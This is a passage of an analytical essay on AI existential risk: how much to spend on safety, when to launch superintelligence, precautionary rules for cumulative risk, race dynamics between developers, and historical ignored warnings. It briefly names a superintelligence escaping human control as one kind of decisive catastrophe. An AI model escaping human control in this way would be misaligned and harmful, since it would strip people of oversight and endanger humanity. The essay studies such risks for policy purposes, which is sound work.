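If the probability only halves from one row to the next, each row adds more expected harm than the one before, and the total grows without limit. If the probability falls tenfold each time, the total never exceeds 0.017.

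Both distributions in the table are fat-tailed in the technical sense, so a fat tail is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. The economist William Nordhaus made this point in reply. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem's conditions are limited and leave out a wide range of uncertain situations. A later draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, includes a simple version. If the probability density of ending up with a very low level of consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, the expected loss is finite only when

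γ < k + 2

A lower k means a fatter tail. The loss is finite with γ = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with γ = 3.5 and k = 1. For the loss to be infinite, therefore, people have to be very averse to risk or the tail has to be very fat.

The theorem also requires the harm to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus objected that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. No real society would do this. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

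Weitzman himself needed a limit of this kind to get a usable answer, and suggested a very large value for avoiding the end of civilisation. He still argued that the answer then depends heavily on that value. Suppose the harm in the table can't exceed 1,024. If the probability halves each time, the total expected harm is about 0.95, and raising the limit to 4,096 doubles it. If the probability falls tenfold each time, raising the limit makes almost no difference.

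Nordhaus also objected that the theorem describes how bad the prospects are but does not include any policy. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, they would be no reason to spend money on deflection, however much they added to the expected loss. He also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. That record is less useful for judging extinction risk, because extinction cannot appear in it.

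Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities, and the simple ideas do hold up better. An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because they are unlikely may leave out most of the expected harm. But the harm from extinction is probably finite, so people can ask how much they should give up to avoid it.

### Ten million dollars a life

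US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. The figure reflects how much people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied a value of $10 million per life to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent, though Jones doubts that this was the ideal amount.

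The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. Jones therefore works out the best share of GDP to spend on safety, s, from three factors:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones thinks the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, is plausibly at least 0.01. He sets the risk at 1 per cent. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least this much, but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

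In his full model, the first dollars spent on safety do more good than later ones. The baseline case assumes that AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. If a year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable part, optimal spending would fall to 7.2 per cent, because each dollar would buy less safety. It would also fall, to 12.5 per cent, if a year's GDP removed four-fifths, because less money would be enough.

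The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the draft, this happens if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending is a fifth as effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations.

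These figures look much too high for the risks he assumes. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, lowers the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 a person. Even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so by the paper's own standard the country should spend nothing. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of ten years of spending as if it were one year's. The 1.8 per cent has the same problem, and makes more sense as a total for the whole period than as a yearly rate.

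Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best yearly spending is then:

| Risk of extinction over ten years | Figure in the draft | Figure if all ten years of spending count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 5% | More than 15.8% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | More than 15.8% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |

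Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent, so the argument for large spending holds if the risk is 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but not if it is 1 per cent. In the published chapter, Jones keeps the $100,000 figure and still suggests that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. Jones also argues that at least 1 per cent a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

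### What people pay to avoid asteroids

The value people place on avoiding extinction may differ from the sum of what they would pay to protect each life. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, tested this using American spending on defence against asteroids. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending had lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, that means about 4,000 fewer expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's method would put each life at $7.5 million after ten years, ten times as much.

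Public opposition doesn't explain this, since 60 per cent of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. Chevalier suggests that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely to me, but either way the spending shows what a government has been willing to pay, not what it ought to pay.

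Her other worry is that countries will leave the spending to each other. If American research makes AI safer, countries that paid nothing benefit too. Worse, if the United States restricts its own AI companies, a country that badly wants the economic benefits may take more risks. Jones's model has a single decision-maker who receives all the benefits of the spending. It therefore gives the best amount for the world to spend, which is more than any single country has a selfish reason to spend.

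Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach even stronger conclusions than Jones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that a rational person would devote massive resources to reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and in some cases would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

### Growth against survival

The model of safety spending assumes that someone will develop AI. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on γ, which also measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

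A simple version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and society can switch it off at any time and keep what it has gained. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose the multiple starts at six. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra goods, so the multiple rises. Once it reaches ten, they should switch the AI off.

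| γ | Consumption when society should stop | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Economists disagree too much about γ to settle the matter, since all three values are common in their models. But the table shows that for most people who are already comfortable, greater wealth alone is a poor reason to accept a large risk of extinction.

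Better health is a much stronger reason to accept risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra goods do. According to Jones's summary of the earlier paper, relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. For example, someone who only wanted to live as many years as possible would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death if surviving doubled her remaining life expectancy.

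### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

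He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he expects it to cure ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

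x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.97

On these assumptions, people who want to live as long as possible should accept up to a 97 per cent risk of extinction rather than never have superintelligence. If superintelligence extended their remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33 per cent.

People can also wait for safety research to lower the risk, but some of them will die in the meantime. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, and the yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, Bostrom finds that the best delay is

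t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the formula gives these delays in years:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Each percentage fall is relative to the current risk, so a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent is 45 per cent a year later. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more people than die during the wait. The longest delays are for high risks that fall slowly but steadily, because waiting achieves little if research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

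The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a death rate of one person in 40 a year, but the 170,000 deaths a day worldwide amount to less than 1 per cent of the population a year. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year delay. If the death rate before the launch were 1 per cent a year, the best delay for a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year would rise from 9.4 years to about 17.

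Bostrom then adds other things people might care about. For the same starting risk and rate of progress, his formulas give:

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life is twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years |
| The same discount, and life is ten times as good after the launch | 4.1 years |

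Discounting the future makes people willing to wait longer here, because it shrinks the value of the centuries they hope to gain. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, because people who discount the future want the better life soon. However good that life would be, the delay in this example never falls below about 3.6 years, because people must survive the launch to enjoy it.

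People may also care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this with a γ for years of life, which he sets at 0.26 based on health studies. If both lifespans are treated as certain, this lowers the 97 per cent limit to about 93 per cent. But a γ of 0.9 would lower it to about 30 per cent, so the result depends a good deal on whether studies of ordinary lifespans can show how people value centuries of life.

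In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that old, ill and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the delay. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

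### Objections to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom had left out future generations, since his earlier work had done so much to draw attention to them. Häggström accepts that Bostrom is open about the omission, but complains that this lets him disown the reckless conclusions while still spreading them. Bostrom has replied to critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations, but left this out because the paper was already long.

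This is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy, but a less convincing one of the operation metaphor. Bostrom presents the metaphor as the appropriate comparison without repeating that it only works if future people do not count.

Häggström also objects that the paper misrepresents people alive today. Many of them want humanity to continue, and he expects that most would react with disbelief if offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Bostrom does discuss concern for other people, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier launch for hers. A wish for humanity to survive, however, has no opposing wish to cancel it out. In his replies to critics, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes but doubted that these wishes have much influence on what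 governments do.

The assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years is also a weak point, because a superintelligence might not be able to stop ageing, or its owners might not share the treatment. Suppose an ordinary person has only a 10 per cent chance of getting it, and would otherwise live her usual 40 more years. Her life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years, and the most risk she should accept would fall from 97 per cent to 77 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, the limit would be about 25 per cent. The conclusion that some risk is worth taking is therefore fairly robust, but the limit depends heavily on how likely she is to get the treatment.

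Doctors might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. But he treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is. Anyone who thinks it fairly likely should want a longer delay than his main tables show, and more government spending on research into ageing.

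The objection about consent is the hardest to answer. A patient chooses a risky operation for herself, while a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He takes Bostrom's silence on the subject as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". Bostrom's calculation could still help people decide how to vote, since it shows what they stand to gain or lose, but it does not give anyone the right to decide for them.

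### The price of safety and the price of delay

Jones and Bostrom both count only people alive now in their main results, but they ask different questions, so Jones seems to call for great caution and Bostrom for haste. Jones takes the launch as given and asks how much money people should spend to make it safer. Bostrom asks how many deaths people should accept while they wait for safety to improve at a given rate. A person could consistently want to spend a great deal on safety research and not want to wait very long.

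Spending more on safety could also shorten the best delay. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching today is 50 per cent, and more spending would make it fall by 50 per cent a year instead of 10 per cent. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best delay would then drop from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 3 per cent. Life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to about 1,230. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for safety than someone who expects an ordinary lifespan.

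The two approaches would conflict if more money could not speed up progress, for example because researchers needed years to observe how AI systems behave. Delay would then be the only way to lower the risk, and people who could otherwise have been saved would die during the wait.

### When future generations count

In Bostrom's formula, x can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then as bad as the certainty that 97 per cent of people die. In Parfit's comparison of the two wars, by contrast, killing everyone was so much worse because no survivors would be left to rebuild. A calculation that counts only existing people leaves out this difference.

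Even a little concern for future people changes the results a lot. Jones adds one future generation, the same size as the present population, and values each of its lives twice as much because its members have all of their years ahead of them. This raises the baseline answer from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. If all ten years of spending count, the answer rises from zero to about 5 per cent, so concern for one later generation is enough to justify spending on a 1 per cent risk.

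The effect on delay is much bigger if every future life counts as much as a present one. With Bostrom's earlier estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a year's delay that costs 62 million lives is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by even a millionth of a percentage point. But people who care only about humanity's survival still have a reason not to wait for ever, because something else might destroy humanity first. If other dangers carry a yearly risk h, and a successful launch would remove them, the best time to launch is when the risk from the launch has fallen to

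h ÷ (h + r)

The table compares different views for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What people care about | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own years of life | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Their own years, but they would give up a tenth of them for future generations | About 20 years | 6% |
| Only humanity's survival, with other dangers at 0.1% a year | About 38 years | 1% |
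| Only humanity's survival, with other dangers at 1% a year | About 17 years | 9% |

The second row is probably closest to what most people want, since they care about humanity's future but don't give trillions of unborn people the same weight as their own children. They would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to cut the risk of extinction by about two-thirds. Counting future generations does not always require a very long delay, as the last row shows. If other dangers are serious and only a superintelligence can remove them, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch slightly sooner than someone in the second row. If people can reduce those dangers in other ways, as Baum recommended, that person can wait much longer.

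## What if the risk comes from many small steps by many developers?

Bostrom's calculation is about a single launch, but most technologies arrive as a series of products, each of which may add only a little danger. Suppose a precautionary rule forbids any activity with more than a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and developers submit 50 AI systems to a regulator separately. Each release adds an independent extinction risk of 0.2 per cent, so the regulator approves all 50. Their combined risk is about 9.5 per cent, so she would have refused them if they had been proposed as a single programme.

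The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Time for caution* (2022) that risk that comes from many small steps is a general problem for precautionary rules. Risks serious enough to trigger a rule usually build up over time, so a regulator who applies the rule to one decision at a time may never have to act.

### A budget for risk

Thoma concludes that a precautionary rule has to cover a series of decisions. In the example, the regulator could apply the 1 per cent limit to the combined risk of all the releases. Five releases would almost reach that limit, so she would refuse the sixth.

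Thoma thinks even this kind of rule tempts regulators to put off stopping, partly because thresholds are vague. If the rule forbids "serious" risk without giving a figure, no single release turns an acceptable total into a serious one, so the regulator can always approve one more and promise to stop next time. The regulator can prevent this by setting an exact limit, but the limit will be somewhat arbitrary, and applying it will require precise estimates of tiny risks. If each release adds 0.1 per cent instead of 0.2, the same limit allows ten releases instead of five.

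The other difficulty is that people tend to ignore risks they have already survived. After five releases without a disaster, the sixth is no more dangerous than the first. A regulator who looks only ahead will treat the risk budget as unused, approve five more, and eventually approve all 50. To keep to the plan, she has to count risks that have already passed and reject a product as safe as those she approved. The sixth developer's customers then lose the benefits, and the developer can fairly complain that it was refused only because it applied later.

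This complaint is much weaker if the earlier releases are still dangerous, as engineered insects would be if they were still breeding in the wild. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency* models a similar case, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on the stock of past actions and rises after a tipping point. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* treats precaution as a cap that nobody can change for a fixed period. Such a cap can help only if the decision-maker might pass the tipping point without noticing, because if she would know at once, she would keep to her best plan anyway.

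A rule with no threshold would block small risks, but it would also forbid any release with the slightest risk. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, most defenders of the principle want to allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. To do so, they need either a threshold or permission to ignore small differences in risk, and either one can allow a long series of small steps.

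An expected-value rule handles this problem better. If extinction counts as −1,000, each release has an expected loss of about 2, and the regulator approves only those with larger benefits. Even small risks count under this rule, but she again needs to estimate the probability of extinction from each release.

### One system or the whole programme?

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Thoma's argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. If officials judge one slightly more advanced system on its own, they will find that it adds very little risk and could be valuable in medicine or public services. Vredenburgh thinks the precautionary principle would then probably require them to go ahead. If they judge all decisions about advanced AI together, the principle would probably recommend caution. She concludes that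 the principle doesn't specify whether to judge such decisions separately or together. Officials also can't look for a policy that both approaches support, because the approaches give opposite answers.

Most versions of the principle would not "require" the release, because a rule that hasn't been triggered leaves the decision to other considerations, though these may well favour release. But Vredenburgh identifies a real gap, which a company could exploit by dividing a system with a 2 per cent risk into ten updates with a risk of 0.2 per cent each. A regulator could respond by judging each company's systems together, but 50 companies with one system each would still pass. If she judged all AI together, she might block a hospital's X-ray software, which adds practically no risk of extinction.

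Vredenburgh thinks the choice will depend on how far ahead politicians look, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic. The alternative is to wait for an accident that persuades the public to support a ban. The accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds without ending humanity. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would also be using the victims as a mere means, which many moral theories forbid.

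### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, such as a superintelligence escaping human control. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use of AI, and political and economic instability gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

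The 50 releases are a decisive risk, even though the total risk builds up, because any one of them could cause the catastrophe. With an accumulative risk, no single release could cause it. An official might therefore measure the direct effects of every product perfectly and still find nothing that triggers the rule. She can't add the harms together either, because they interact. For example, false news may do limited damage while people trust their banks, but start a panic after cyberattacks have closed several of them. Kasirzadeh thinks setting a critical threshold would require risk assessments, evidence from past trends, a range of expert opinion and regular updating.

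Gradual damage may also produce no early accident to learn from. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which kept less and less cash in reserve over several decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants similar tests of society's vulnerability to AI. A government could, for instance, test whether hospitals and power grids can run for a week without AI, and restrict its further use if they can't.

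That is a better remedy for gradual damage than a limit on each product. But it is much easier to see how misinformation and instability could destroy a country's institutions than how they could kill every human, so Kasirzadeh's argument is stronger for existential risk in the broad sense than for extinction.

### Why both developers may go ahead

A regulator can enforce a risk budget only if she controls all the releases. When the developers are in different countries, there may be no such regulator, and each developer's best choice then depends on what it expects the others to do.

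*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can develop the technology at a normal pace or accelerate by giving safety less attention. Exactly one finishes first. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20. At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of winning, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance. If either accelerates, each bears an expected loss of 10 from the extra danger. Each cell of the table lists the first country's result first.

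| | Second country keeps a normal pace | Second country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First country keeps a normal pace** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **First country accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

The first country does better by accelerating, whatever the second does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the second keeps to a normal pace, and 50 instead of 26 if the second accelerates. The second country faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both kept to a normal pace.

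The result changes if the danger is large enough. If x is the chance that a country wins at a normal pace while its rival accelerates, then accelerating alone brings an extra benefit of

(0.5 − x) × (value of first place − value of second place)

Here that is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared loss were 30 instead of 10, a country that accelerated alone would get 54, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. Neither country would then want to break an agreement it expected the other to keep. But a country that expected its rival to accelerate would still accelerate too, because it would get 30 that way and only 6 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for this kind of reason.

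*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the chance of extinction at which mutual restraint becomes stable. This threshold is 10 per cent if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when countries are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

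In the table, a second country that accelerates is assumed to add no danger beyond what the first has already caused. If its acceleration instead caused a further loss of more than 24 to each country, it would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated.

Countries also choose more than once, so each can threaten to accelerate later if the other accelerates now. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat works best when careful development brings large benefits along the way and the decisive breakthrough, after which the threat no longer works, is unlikely to come soon.

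### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result about a race that has already begun. Two countries can each launch an advanced AI system. Let V be the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the loss each country suffers if it isn't, and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected values are

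Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Suppose V is 40, π is 80 per cent, D is 200 and I is 10. The leader can expect −18 and the follower −40, so each country wants to launch before the other, even though launching leaves it worse off than if nobody launched. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the figures would be −378 and −400, but the leader would still be 22 better off than the follower because both face the same expected loss from the disaster.

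In this example, a country will launch first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but launching has a positive expected value for that country only when the prize is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If both countries' losses are counted, the prize should be worth at least 112.5 to justify a launch. A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify a launch but not the prize at which a country will launch first.

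The result depends on three conditions: the winner takes nearly everything, the disaster harms both countries equally, and the rival will launch an equally dangerous system if this country waits. The condition about the rival matters most. If the rival would also hold back, waiting would be worth 0, far better than −18. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the choice of whether to start one. But even during a race, the rival might use the extra time for safety research. If its later system had a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the country that waited could expect −10, making waiting the better choice.

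Each developer may also believe that its own system is safer than its rivals'. If a country thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it has an extra incentive to launch first, worth the difference in risk times the loss from a disaster, or 0.1 × 200 = 20. That exceeds the cost of launching, so the country would launch even if the prize were worthless. The incentive grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers who most fear extinction may race the hardest.

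Tan's remedies change what the countries gain and lose. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 per cent of the prize would remove the reason to launch too early. A regulator could instead require developers to deposit money, which they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate. To match the full harm, the deposit would have to be twice each country's loss from the disaster. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the loss were global ruin. Smaller deposits would still discourage some launches.

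### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can take too many risks even when none of them is trying to beat the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles. All 20 care only about the common good. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

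The more people who can act alone, the more likely that at least one badly overestimates the benefits. Suppose a project's true value is −1 and each person's estimate has a random, independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile.

| People able to act alone | Chance that somebody goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
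| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Real developers read much of the same research and make some of the same mistakes, so each additional developer raises the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead by less than if their errors were independent. Still, a developer who finds that everyone else has decided against a project should suspect that it has overestimated the project's value. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information, demanding a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or accepting a majority vote. In an example with five people whose errors are independent and equally likely, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 58 per cent if anyone can act alone to about 3 per cent under a majority vote.

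The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's permission, because the most pessimistic person then decides and the group will reject too many good projects. The argument therefore doesn't support precaution in general. For example, a rule that let any one of 20 governments veto a vaccine would also be a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures. The record of past mavericks is also a limited guide to extinction risk, because humanity survived all their mistakes.

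### Does it help if one developer holds back?

A cautious developer can refuse to take part in a race, but whether this makes anyone safer is a matter of dispute. Suppose a careful company has a 60 per cent chance of building the first superintelligence, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction if it does. Its rival has a 40 per cent chance, with a 30 per cent risk. The total risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

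Now the careful company spends more time on safety. This halves its own risk to 5 per cent but reduces its chance of being first to 40 per cent. If the rival changes nothing, the total risk rises to 20 per cent. The best argument against holding back alone is that a company can make its own system safer but the world more dangerous, because a less careful company becomes more likely to win.

A company with a lead can slow down for a while before this happens. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that starts six months ahead can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, though that figure mostly reflects the catch-up time built into the model. In the model of a single AI company that Gan used to study safety research, the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. A 12-month pause at the start of the most dangerous period prevents about seven times as much danger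 as it adds. A pause that begins after about month 13 adds more danger than it prevents, because a powerful system stays in use during the pause.

The best argument for holding back is that rivals may slow down too, because they no longer need to move as fast to win. If the rival's risk in the example fell from 30 to 20 per cent, the total would be 14 per cent instead of 18. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect in a scenario with three equal companies. When one slows down, the others cut the share of their computing power that goes to making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that bound all three would lower it to about 4 per cent, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of that reduction.

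Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, explain why a company that cares only about profit might respond to restraint: a disaster would end its profits too. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. Companies can change speed at any time, so a leader can stop and let safety research catch up. Everyone races when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and companies can restrain themselves without a government. This is almost the opposite of Tan's result, mainly because Tan's countries cannot make the world safer by waiting.

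Giving up the lead may also do less harm than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a country gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it stays in control of its systems, and rushing makes that less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with others, because by racing it could provoke the competition it fears.

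Holding back alone therefore seems most likely to help when the developer has a lead to spare, acts early and has rivals who also fear a disaster. In the example, the rival's risk only has to fall from 30 per cent to below about 27 per cent for the careful company's restraint to make the world safer. But that risk may not fall at all if the rival doesn't believe in the danger.

Rivals must also be able to see that the company has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their newest systems can do, because one of them could build a large lead before the others noticed. But Tan warns that openness can be dangerous near the end of a race, because a country that can see its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system first.

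## Does precaution hold back innovation, and how often are its warnings false?

Models of races and delays rely mostly on assumed figures. But governments have been restricting dangerous products for more than a century, and researchers have searched that record for mistakes. They looked for cases where officials ignored a warning that turned out to be right, and for cases where officials restricted something harmless.

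### Warnings that officials ignored

The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards and dates the first warnings about them. Reports of radiation injuries appeared in 1896. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, and Britain banned the last type 101 years later.

In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, published in 2013, David Gee finds that only five of 34 case studies describe precautionary action, such as France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho. In a few other case studies, officials acted quickly once people had been harmed. Four to seven cases of a very rare cancer, or of damaged sperm, were enough to prompt action on two chemicals and a hormone drug.

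Warnings about leaded petrol went unheeded for decades. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The following year the manufacturer suspended sales, and the US government held a one-day hearing at which senior public health scientists warned against leaded petrol. Sales resumed in 1926, after a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no grounds for a ban. According to Gee, the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into leaded petrol until the 1970s, so regulators depended on its evidence. As American refiners removed the lead, the average level in the blood of children aged one to five fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 3.6 around 1990. In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6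 each. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

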